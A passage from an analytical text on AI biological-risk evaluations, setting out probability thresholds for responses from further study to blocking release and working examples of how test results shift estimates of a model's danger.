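| Study the model further | 1/10,000 | 0.01% | A plausible link to a threat model |
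| Add safeguards | 1/1,000 | 0.1% | Stable scores that respond to relevant knowledge |
| Limit access to vetted users | 1/100 | 1% | Signs that it measures more than general ability, and a rough false-alarm rate |
| Block release | 1/10 | 9% | Agreement with laboratory trials or other evidence from outside the test |

Even a crude proxy can be good enough to trigger more study. Casper and colleagues defend rules that make developers register any model above a certain cost or amount of computing power, although both are poor measures of risk. If such a rule covers a low-risk model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

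The same result can justify one measure and not another. In the earlier example, the moderate test raised the estimate of danger from 2% to 5.2%. With the figures in this table, that would justify limiting access to vetted users but not blocking the release. A developer who wanted to block it would need a better test or independent evidence.

Declaring a model safe requires the strongest proof, because the developer would then go without even inexpensive safeguards. With these costs, the probability that the model is dangerous would have to be below 0.1%. If the developer's initial estimate were 2%, a reassuring result from the strong test, which misses one dangerous model in 20, would lower it only to 0.11%. A second test would help only if it did not tend to miss the same models. The developer would also need to show that the tests drew out the model's best performance and covered every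 step at which it might help an attacker. No current set of biological tests covers every step.
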